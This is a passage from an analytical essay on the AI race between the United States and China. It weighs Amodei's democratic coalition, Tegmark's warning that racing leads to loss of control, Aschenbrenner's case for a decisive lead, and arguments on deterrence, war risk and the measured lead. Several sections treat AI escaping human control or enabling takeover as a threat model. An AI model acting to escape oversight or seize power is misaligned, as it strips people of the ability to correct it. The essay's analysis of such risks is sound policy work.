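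In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes laws based on some of this. He would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. For such weapons elsewhere, he would either give courts or a legal panel an off switch or have the weapons trained to seek out legitimate oversight. Anyone facing adverse government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

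Most of these limits protect people from their own government. Foreigners get less protection, since the surveillance limit covers only domestic surveillance and Amodei accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons against foreign enemies. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. But it isn't clear who could enforce the taboo against the coalition if it had military superiority over everyone else.

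Amodei's advice on pace has changed as well. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to scale quickly. In January 2026 he still called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on alone, but he thought democracies could slow down slightly. He argued that denying autocracies chips would delay them by a few years, and that democracies could use this time to build powerful AI more carefully while remaining comfortably ahead. He doesn't think the delay could last longer, because he expects China to make its own chips eventually.

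### Why Amodei won't settle for a balance of power

Democracies wouldn't need superiority if rival powers could reliably deter each other, but Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons will be enough to ensure this. Powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also be taken over through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He accepts that deterrence may still work, but considers the stakes too high to rely on it.

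He then makes two arguments against relying on a balance of power in AI itself. One is about a runaway lead:

1. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against powerful AI, for instance by matching the other side's drones or stopping its cyberattacks.
2. A country's safety therefore depends on a balance of power in AI.
3. Each generation of AI can help design and train the next.
4. The leader may therefore keep extending its lead until nobody can catch up, which would end the balance.
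5. Democracies must make sure that an authoritarian country doesn't reach this self-reinforcing loop first.

The third premise is the best supported. Amodei reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeds up work on its successors. But this speedup produces a runaway lead only if the leader gains more from the loop than its pursuers, who have AI researchers of their own and may be able to copy or steal its models. The conclusion also depends on the claim that a general halt is impossible, because an agreement that kept everyone out of the loop would keep authoritarian countries out too.

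The other argument is about repression, and it applies even if the balance holds:

1. Suppose that several powers have powerful AI and none can overpower the others.
2. Each government could still use its AI to repress its own people.
3. Those people would have no powerful AI with which to defend themselves, so they would find it very hard to overthrow their rulers.
4. The world could therefore split into lasting autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
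5. So it is important to prevent AI-enabled autocracy even if no country takes over the world.

The third premise is in tension with *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei suggested that uncensored AI could give individuals powerful tools to undermine repressive governments. He may have changed his mind, or he may think such tools would arrive too late or be too weak against a government's data centres.

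The repression argument justifies much more power than the argument about a runaway lead. To guard against conquest, a country needs only enough power to defend itself, but to end repression elsewhere, it must be able to override governments that threaten nobody abroad. Amodei accepts this to some extent, writing that a coalition with predominance in AI could contain autocracies and "limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

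His argument also exposes the break-even formula's assumption that a safe world without a hegemon has a value of 1. Suppose that autocratic spheres make such a world worth only 0.8. In the earlier example, abstaining avoided catastrophe and led to that world 70% of the time, so the expected value of abstaining falls by another 0.14. The most domination that a supporter of the bid could accept then rises from 0.075 to 0.25. This higher limit applies only if the winner ends the repression. If the winner only contains the autocracies, their people remain repressed and are also dominated by a foreign power.

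### A race that kills the winner

Tegmark's main objection in *The Hopium Wars* is that the entente would destroy the democracies it is meant to protect. He reasons as follows:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China almost certainly will too.
2. Both sides will then almost certainly cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
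4. Whoever finishes first will therefore probably lose control of its AI, and both sides will lose massively.

Tegmark calls the AI race a "suicide race" rather than an arms race because he thinks the winner would end up no better off than the loser. He expects an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, not the "eternal 1991" of democratic dominance that the entente's supporters hope for. He recommends building controllable "tool AI" instead.

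Most of Tegmark's evidence concerns the third premise. By October 2024, forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while work on control had gone more slowly than many researchers expected. Companies mostly trained language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and he considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

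Tegmark also challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. He doesn't believe that companies have secret plans, because a company that lost the race would much prefer its competitor's AGI to be under control. This is a good point, but a company might still keep a plan secret because its methods would help competitors build more powerful AI.

Amodei thinks authoritarian countries would keep building AI even if every company in the democracies stopped, so Western restraint wouldn't prevent the race. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he argued that a racing dynamic exists precisely when democracies are not ahead. A side with a large lead has time to test its systems properly, and chip controls are meant to provide that lead.

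Companies inside democracies would still compete with each other, and Amodei wants the law to deal with that. His June 2026 essay proposes independent testing of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Governments could block a model that failed.

Amodei also disputes how likely loss of control is. He doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he regards the usual argument that AI will seek power as a vague story about incentives. In his company's research, models seem to inherit many humanlike personalities from their training data rather than pursue one goal relentlessly. He still expects some models to behave in strange and destructive ways, and calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability".

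The buffer is the strongest part of the reply, but it works only if developers can solve the control problem before it runs out. Tegmark is willing to wait another couple of decades for AGI, while Amodei thinks denying chips to autocracies can delay them by only a few years. That might be enough if developers need two more years to make AI safe, but if they need 20, the coalition will use up the buffer and face the same race as before.

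Amodei doesn't explain what the coalition should do in that case. In June he accepted that the most powerful systems might become like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need much tougher regulation, but he left the measures for later. He told ChinaTalk that his plan to stay ahead while guarding against one's own AI "may be futile". In January 2026 he complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation. Without chip controls, the coalition has a much smaller buffer.

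Self-interest may also explain some of the support for the entente. Tegmark raises the possibility that companies like the argument for "scaling quickly" because it helps them avoid regulation, though he doesn't pursue it. Anthropic makes its money from powerful AI, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. However, Amodei is now asking for governments to have the power to block his own company's products.

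### Loss of control or permanent autocracy?

The main disagreement may be over whether loss of control is more likely or more dangerous than permanent authoritarianism, as a commenter on Tegmark's post suggested. The commenter said that Amodei puts the chance of doom from AI at 5–25%, and guessed that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it.

In the break-even formula, the acceptable risk depends heavily on these two probabilities. Suppose someone considers rule by an autocratic rival almost as bad as catastrophe (h = 0.9) and thinks democratic hegemony would be worth a tenth less than a free world (d = 0.1). As before, the bid succeeds 80% of the time if there is no catastrophe, and abstaining carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The table shows how much risk this person could accept from the bid.

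| Chance that a rival dominates if democracies abstain (r) | The bid pays only if its catastrophe risk (cU) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 50% |
| 0.3 | about 21% |
| 0.1 | about 2% |

Someone who thinks autocracy will probably win by default could support a very dangerous race, but someone who thinks this unlikely should refuse even a slightly risky one, unless racing makes catastrophe less likely than abstaining does. Tegmark thinks it "highly unlikely" that anyone will solve control in time if developers keep scaling quickly, so his cU is probably well above 50%. He would reject the entente even if he came to share Amodei's fear of autocracy.

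The risk of misalignment is easier to study than the risk of permanent autocracy. Researchers can look for early signs of misalignment in existing models, although these may be weak evidence about much more capable systems. Nobody can similarly test whether an AI-enabled autocracy would last forever. Past autocracies all needed human soldiers and police, so their collapses are a poor guide to regimes that don't.

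### When a supplier says no to the Pentagon

The entente also depends on how the leading democracy would use its power. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can set limits on that use.

Anthropic's contracts barred using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree, but it refused on February 26.

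The government did much more than cancel a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. The court called the government's record in support of these actions "slim".

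Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the designations rested on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| Date in 2026 | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | Temporarily blocked one designation, calling the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" | Refused to pause the other designation |
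| August–September | Ruled against the government | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

In an April decision quoted by MeriTalk, the appeals court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. In September, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

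The government's position rests on a reasonable principle. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and an army that needs a company's permission to act is to that extent under the company's power. Amodei himself includes AI companies in his list of threats.

Anthropic's lawyer answered that if the model doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Such power is close to Pettit's definition of domination. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.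 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Limiting AI to "any lawful use" may still allow a great deal. A month before the dispute came to a head, Amodei gave the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. He wrote that this would probably be constitutional, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' attitudes and loyalties. Anthropic meant its contract terms to fill such gaps in the law until legislators did.

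The dispute suggests a single supplier can refuse to take part but can't do much to limit a determined government. OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the department, which later stopped using Anthropic's products. The outcome might have been different if every leading company had insisted on the same terms. The courts did better than the contract, since one ruled against the government, but neither case decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. Anyone who supports the entente because democracies have good safeguards should probably assume a somewhat higher d after this episode, especially for foreigners, since Anthropic's surveillance clause protected only Americans even when it was in force.

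### Coalitions on paper and in practice

By June 2026, Amodei's proposed entente had more explicit rules for its members. They would share chips and chip-making equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, share the economic benefits and defend each other. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but it would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei wants for the United States. By his account, American law still lets the government buy citizens' data in bulk for analysis, so the United States, the coalition's natural leader, does not yet meet that standard.

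The ending is also softer than in 2024. Amodei would ideally like the whole world to join the coalition, which would "contain and outcompete" any regimes that remain committed to repression. But he still wants life outside it to become less and less attractive.

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) objects that such a coalition leaves out most of the people at risk. An engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI would cross the coalition's borders, and inspectors need access to the places where the dangers are, which may be in rival countries. Ryan notes that nuclear safeguards were designed for rivals as well as allies. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor cyber defenses.

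Ryan concedes that verification is hard, and that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001. His alternative, which includes a United Nations process and a certifying body with broader legitimacy, would need the cooperation of the rivals that Amodei considers impossible to restrain. But his complaint about legitimacy holds even if that alternative fails, because countries that have to follow rules they had no part in writing are under someone else's control, whether or not the rules are good.

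Others have proposed similar coalitions. Under "Chips for Peace", a plan published by the Institute for Law & AI, the United States and its democratic allies would lead in AI and use their position to promote security and prosperity. This plan is also modeled on Eisenhower's speech.

The closest existing arrangement to the entente is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration in December 2025, and it has since grown to 26 countries and the European Union. Its members include Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, so democracy is clearly not a condition of membership. It also lacks the limits on repression that Amodei wants. A coalition that admits autocracies for their energy, money or minerals might still beat China, but it would do little about autocratic spheres.

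Pax Silica also suggests how smaller members might fare. In May 2026 the head of a Philippine government agency said the United States had asked for a planned industrial zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American personnel. The Philippines refused. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, denied having sought immunity. A junior partner could evidently still refuse, but the United States had nothing like a decisive advantage in AI at the time.

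### Who pays, and for what

The entente's main benefit is a lower chance of permanent autocracy, but its drawbacks depend on where people live. Americans would be protected from foreign dictators but would have to rely on courts and legislators to stop their own government from using the same AI tools against them. Citizens of smaller member states would keep their governments but depend on a stronger partner for chips and defense. People in countries like Brazil or Indonesia could join on terms that others had written or stay outside at a growing disadvantage. The Chinese people, who Amodei says are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI-enabled repression, might gain the most if the plan ended that repression. If it did not, they would be subject to both their own government and a foreign coalition.

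Amodei doesn't put a number on how much domination he would accept, but his fears imply that it could be a lot. With h at 0.9, r at 0.6 and equal risks of catastrophe, someone could think that democratic hegemony would destroy up to 45% of the value of a free world and still recommend it. Supporting the entente therefore requires a very pessimistic view of what happens if democracies fall behind, but not much faith in the democracies themselves.

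The coalition would also have to use up part of its lead on safety. If it is three years ahead and spends two years on careful testing, it has one year left to deter or defeat its rivals. Amodei wants democracies to go slowly enough to keep control of their AI and fast enough to win comfortably, but he doesn't say which they should put first if they can't do both.

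## What does the call for a decisive American lead accept, and what does it seek to avoid?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants a lead so long that nobody has to choose between safety and victory. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a country only just ahead would risk its lead by slowing down for safety, and that it takes overwhelming power to make other countries follow safety rules.

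### From the Gulf War to a deal with Beijing

His argument has six steps:

1. The first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete, by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his will abroad and make his rule permanent at home.
4. A treaty wouldn't hold, because whoever secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage.
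5. In a close race, neither side would dare to slow down and make its AI safe.
6. The United States and its allies should therefore build a long lead, use part of it for safety, and offer their rivals a deal once it is clear that they will win.

The Gulf War is Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the first step. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender, yet the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner credits fairly ordinary improvements, such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked better at night. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least as much as the 20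 to 30 years of technology that separated the two armies.

The comparison supports his claim about conventional war. For the claim about nuclear deterrents, he relies on forecasts of what superintelligence could invent.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China's best models only matched those of second-tier American companies. But he estimated that Huawei's AI chips were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's in performance per dollar, and noted that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought the key algorithms could be explained in a one-hour call, so he wanted the government to impose strict security on the AI companies.

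Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty by comparing two kinds of arms control. The agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building more would have gained little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to rearm could threaten everyone else. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be like the second case if a few months' lead were enough to win. But if so small a lead were enough, a state that was falling behind would also have a powerful reason to attack.

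### Cashing in the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by giving a large share of its computing power to research on controlling AI instead of making it more capable. After a six-month pause, a country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind, so he expects it to race on with "no margin at all for safety".

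This works only if the leader is willing to pause and its rivals can't steal what it has built. A stolen copy of an AI that can do AI research would let a less cautious country keep developing AI while the leader paused.

Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, the rivals would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He models this deal on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says ultimately rests on American military power.

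Rivals would have most reason to accept a deal when they knew they had lost, but they would also have most reason to attack then, before the advantage became irreversible. Aschenbrenner intends the deal partly to prevent such a last-ditch attack. He writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and explains in a footnote that states will want to disable enemy superintelligence clusters before somebody pulls away for good. He also sees a real chance that the race will end during a world war.

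He doesn't weigh this danger against the benefits of a longer lead. A two-year lead would leave more time for safety than a two-month one, but it would also give a desperate rival more time to attack.

### Why a pluralist wants one winner

Aschenbrenner says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". He puts his faith in error correction, experimentation, competition and adaptation. A dictator with superintelligence could end all four by crushing dissent and fixing one plan for humanity, and no coup or rebellion could remove him.

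This is a good reason to fear a Chinese victory, but it also counts against an American one. Countries learn from each other's mistakes, and a hegemon could stop them from trying anything it disliked. Aschenbrenner would answer that his deal leaves other countries to run their own affairs, but he also writes that it will be difficult for "anyone" to resist the temptation to use such power. By his own reasoning, American hegemony has some downside, so d in the break-even formula should be above zero.

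He admits that he doesn't know what China's leaders intend and that they might leave other countries alone, but he isn't willing to rely on that. Pettit would agree, and would expect the Chinese to be just as unwilling to rely on American promises.

### Two official texts

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. The Commission wanted to give AI and data-centre companies multi-year government contracts and priority in defense supply. Its recommendation addresses the danger that China acquires AGI first, but not war or loss of control. It doesn't use Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives the leader time for safety.

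*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, aims to remove regulations, build data centres and export American AI to allies. It also covers more dangers than the Commission did. According to NIST, the government's standards agency, the plan directs NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI also looks for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The plan supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems, as well as testing for national security risks, but it doesn't say that developers should slow down if this work fails.

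| Danger | Aschenbrenner | The Commission's recommendation | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| China wins | Main danger | Main danger | Main danger |
| Loss of control | A reason to want a long lead | Not mentioned | A subject for research and testing |
| War caused by the race | Expects strong incentives for first strikes | Not mentioned | Not considered |
| American dominance | Trusts American institutions to limit it | Not counted as a cost | The goal |

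American policy hasn't consistently followed either text. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They add that the Trump administration seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan, however, needs a government that would give up part of its lead to work on alignment.

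### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that there would be much of a military prize to win. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, makes the following argument:

1. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.
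2. To escape this threat, an attacker would need either a first strike that disarmed the other side or a nearly perfect defense.
3. Even superintelligence is unlikely to make either of these reliable.
4. Leading in AI therefore wouldn't let a state safely invade a nuclear power or coerce it over its vital interests.

North Korea illustrates the first premise. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, in which size and skill decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

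Most of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about the third premise. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation in advance. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves at random. It could also keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the forces that hunt them at sea. A missile shield would face similar problems, since an enemy could smuggle bombs in the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

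If Fearon is right, a Chinese lead is less frightening because the United States would keep its deterrent, and an American lead is less useful because China would keep its own. In the break-even formula, this lowers both r and the chance that a bid succeeds. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could make armies much better at taking territory from them. A lead that didn't give the United States control over China could still leave Brazil or Indonesia unable to defend themselves against it.

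Aschenbrenner's best reply is that if superintelligence really compresses decades of military progress into a few years, the leader might strike before its rivals have adapted. Decoys and new submarine bases take years to build, and a government may not start until it sees the danger. Fearon's partial answer is that the attacker also needs factories, trained operators and working equipment. But the attacker can choose when to strike, so the defender must be ready all the time. Aschenbrenner's reply is weaker if states prepare early, and they can disconnect their command systems and diversify their nuclear forces now.

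Rendall and his co-authors add that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. This is a fair warning against dismissing superintelligence, but it is no particular reason to think superintelligence could find every submarine.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, instead argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect AI to do than on the engineering. A state might attack because it wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its weapons. The risk of such a mistake makes the race more dangerous even if Fearon is right, but it doesn't make winning more useful.

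### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. They try to show that anyone who believes this should not want a race. Their argument, in *The Manhattan Trap*, starts from two assumptions that they think advocates of racing need:

1. The first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
2. States care above all about their own survival, act fairly rationally, and know what superintelligence could do.
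3. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence, and would try to steal from it or attack it.
4. An advantage over every rival requires AI to improve so fast that nobody can catch up, which is also when people are most likely to lose control of it.
5. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier.
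6. Both states would therefore be better off if neither built it.

They consider three ways in which the United States could avoid an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have much less reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, in which the United States would have no time for safety. The last case is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because the long lead he wants for safety would remove China's reason to wait.

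The fourth premise is a little weaker. A very fast improvement would be hard to control, but a leader could also build its advantage gradually. Katzke and Futerman think this is less likely, because rivals would have time to steal the technology or intervene. They may be right, but their argument makes the danger of losing control depend partly on how rivals behave.

The weakest step in the argument that the race could provoke war is the one from fearing a rival to attacking it. Rendall and his co-authors, who also oppose the race, give several reasons to doubt that fear would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over an apparently harmless activity. Aschenbrenner could therefore hope that China would be alarmed enough to compete but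 too cautious to attack. Katzke and Futerman answer that China might try sabotage or a limited strike that it expected to contain. The United States also risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, so caution would not guarantee that China held back.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The published table swaps these last two numbers if read in the usual row-first order, but only the values given here fit the text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will too.

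That threshold is low because being left behind is only one point worse than a mutual race. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need to be about 58% confident. Katzke and Futerman say that a state focused on survival would rank being at an enemy's mercy as a worst case, so the 58% threshold may be closer to their own assumptions.

They also describe a case in which a state would still race. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China stays in control. A state concerned only with its own survival would take the 10% risk. It would stop only if evidence lowered its estimate of the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, so the argument for restraint depends heavily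 on inspections.

### Losing the race, or winning it for a dictator

Rendall and colleagues describe a triple risk of losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI. People who argue for racing can easily forget the risk of losing. At most one side can win, and a country that starts a race may push its rival to work harder. Rendall and colleagues don't see China openly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race was created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. They believe the story could still come true if China responded to it.

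Aschenbrenner expects China to join the race fully when AI starts to automate software engineering and earn enormous profits, whatever Americans say about it. He doesn't claim that it had already done so in 2024. If he is right, American restraint would delay a race but not prevent one. China's public statements can't prove or disprove his prediction, because a government might hide a serious effort or change its mind within a year.

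Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how a race would affect the risk of war. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous period comes before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself the problem, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's argument gives little support to Aschenbrenner's position, because he wants American AI companies to keep their work secret.

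Rendall and his co-authors also warn that an American monopoly could empower "*internal* dictators". Courts, elections and soldiers might not be able to restrain whoever controlled a superintelligence, so an American victory could lead to the kind of permanent dictatorship it was meant to prevent.

Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes this more likely, because the project would have to be fast, secret and free of public involvement. Fearon writes that if superintelligence had the godlike powers some people imagine, nobody could safely trust even their own government with it, so racing to get it first would make little sense.

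Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", the checks and balances in their constitution. In his defense, China already has one-party rule, while the United States still has courts and elections that might restrain the leaders of an AI project. An American victory could therefore be dangerous and still be better than a Chinese one.

Even a small chance of dictatorship would matter, though. In the original example, a supporter of the bid could accept a d of at most 0.075. Suppose American hegemony is harmless unless it produces a dictator, who would be as bad as the foreign rival (a loss of 0.6). A one-in-eight chance of that dictator would then reach the limit.

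### How long is the lead?

Estimates of the American lead over China depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. American models have led that index since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be up to nine months.

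Percentages make the two countries look much closer. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. However, a model can score nearly as well as its rival on easy tests and still be much worse at difficult work.

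The apparent size of the American lead depends on the choice of test. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat the best American models at one kind of web programming, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said it had "all but erased" the American lead. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest leading models at cyber tasks. Those tasks are more relevant here because Aschenbrenner thinks superhuman hacking could be one of the first sources of a decisive advantage.

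By December, the best American model scored 65 on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47 and ranked 12th. Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models in the lead again?"), attributes part of this gap to a change in the tests in late October. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth under the old version. Qi thinks the new tests, which include more difficult software and science tasks, may measure a gap that the old ones did not.

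More computing power has not always produced a long lead. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max came out about two months later and scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 147 for Grok 4. Both computing estimates are speculative, and other American models were further ahead. Still, the comparison is some evidence that a country can stay close with far less computing power, which counts against a strategy based on chip controls.

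Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable. Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months rather than four, so progress has probably sped up.

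These comparisons mostly cover released models, and either country might have better ones in private. They also don't measure military power. But if the American lead is roughly seven months, it is less than a third of what Aschenbrenner wanted. Even if a century of military progress happened in ten years, a seven-month lead would be worth about six years of progress, far less than the coalition's lead over Iraq. A six-month safety pause would reduce the American lead to one month.

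The lead could still grow. Qi reports that American companies are trying to stop capabilities from spreading to their rivals, and suspects that AI's growing role in improving AI may matter more than chips. The recent widening of the lead is consistent with this feedback loop, which Aschenbrenner predicted. But one change in ranking, partly caused by new tests, is not strong evidence that the loop has begun to separate the two countries.

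### What different leads would justify

A longer lead should make a bid more likely to succeed and leave more time for safety. The following table gives illustrative numbers, assuming a 20% chance of catastrophe if the United States makes no bid. The moderate view uses the original values for a rival's rule (h = 0.6, r = 0.3). In the fearful view, a rival's rule would be almost as bad as catastrophe and would probably happen without a bid (h = 0.9, r = 0.6).

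| American lead | Chance that the bid succeeds (s) | Risk of catastrophe (cU) | Highest acceptable d, moderate view | Highest acceptable d, fearful view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Seven months | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Two months | 0.60 | 0.30 | No positive value | 0.19 |

On the moderate view, Aschenbrenner's advice makes good sense if the United States has a two-year lead, but almost no sense with the lead it appears to have. This conclusion assumes that a longer lead makes catastrophe less likely. If a two-year lead made a Chinese attack so likely that the total risk was 30% instead of 10%, the moderate view would support the bid only if American hegemony were almost completely harmless (a d below about 0.003).

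Aschenbrenner's own views seem closer to the fearful column, since he writes that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all". People can disagree widely about whether enemy rule is worse than extinction. Katzke and Futerman recount that Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, considered the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treats enemy rule as the worse outcome, which would put h above 1.

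With the fearful numbers, the bid is worth making even with a two-month lead, as long as American hegemony would destroy less than 19% of the value of a free world. But Aschenbrenner warns that such a close race would leave no time for safety and could bring the world to the brink of self-destruction. So someone who shares his fear of Chinese rule would have reason to support the race he most wants to avoid. To rule out that race, he would need to say how small a lead is too small to justify racing, and what the United States should do if its lead is that small.

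## What does mutual deterrence accept, and what does it seek to avoid?

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if rivals let the leader finish. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, predicts that rivals will instead hack, or if necessary bomb, the data centres of any state that makes a bid for AI dominance. It argues that governments should make this threat clear and predictable, so that no state makes such a bid. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War, when neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still strike back.

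### Why a rival's failure is as alarming as its success

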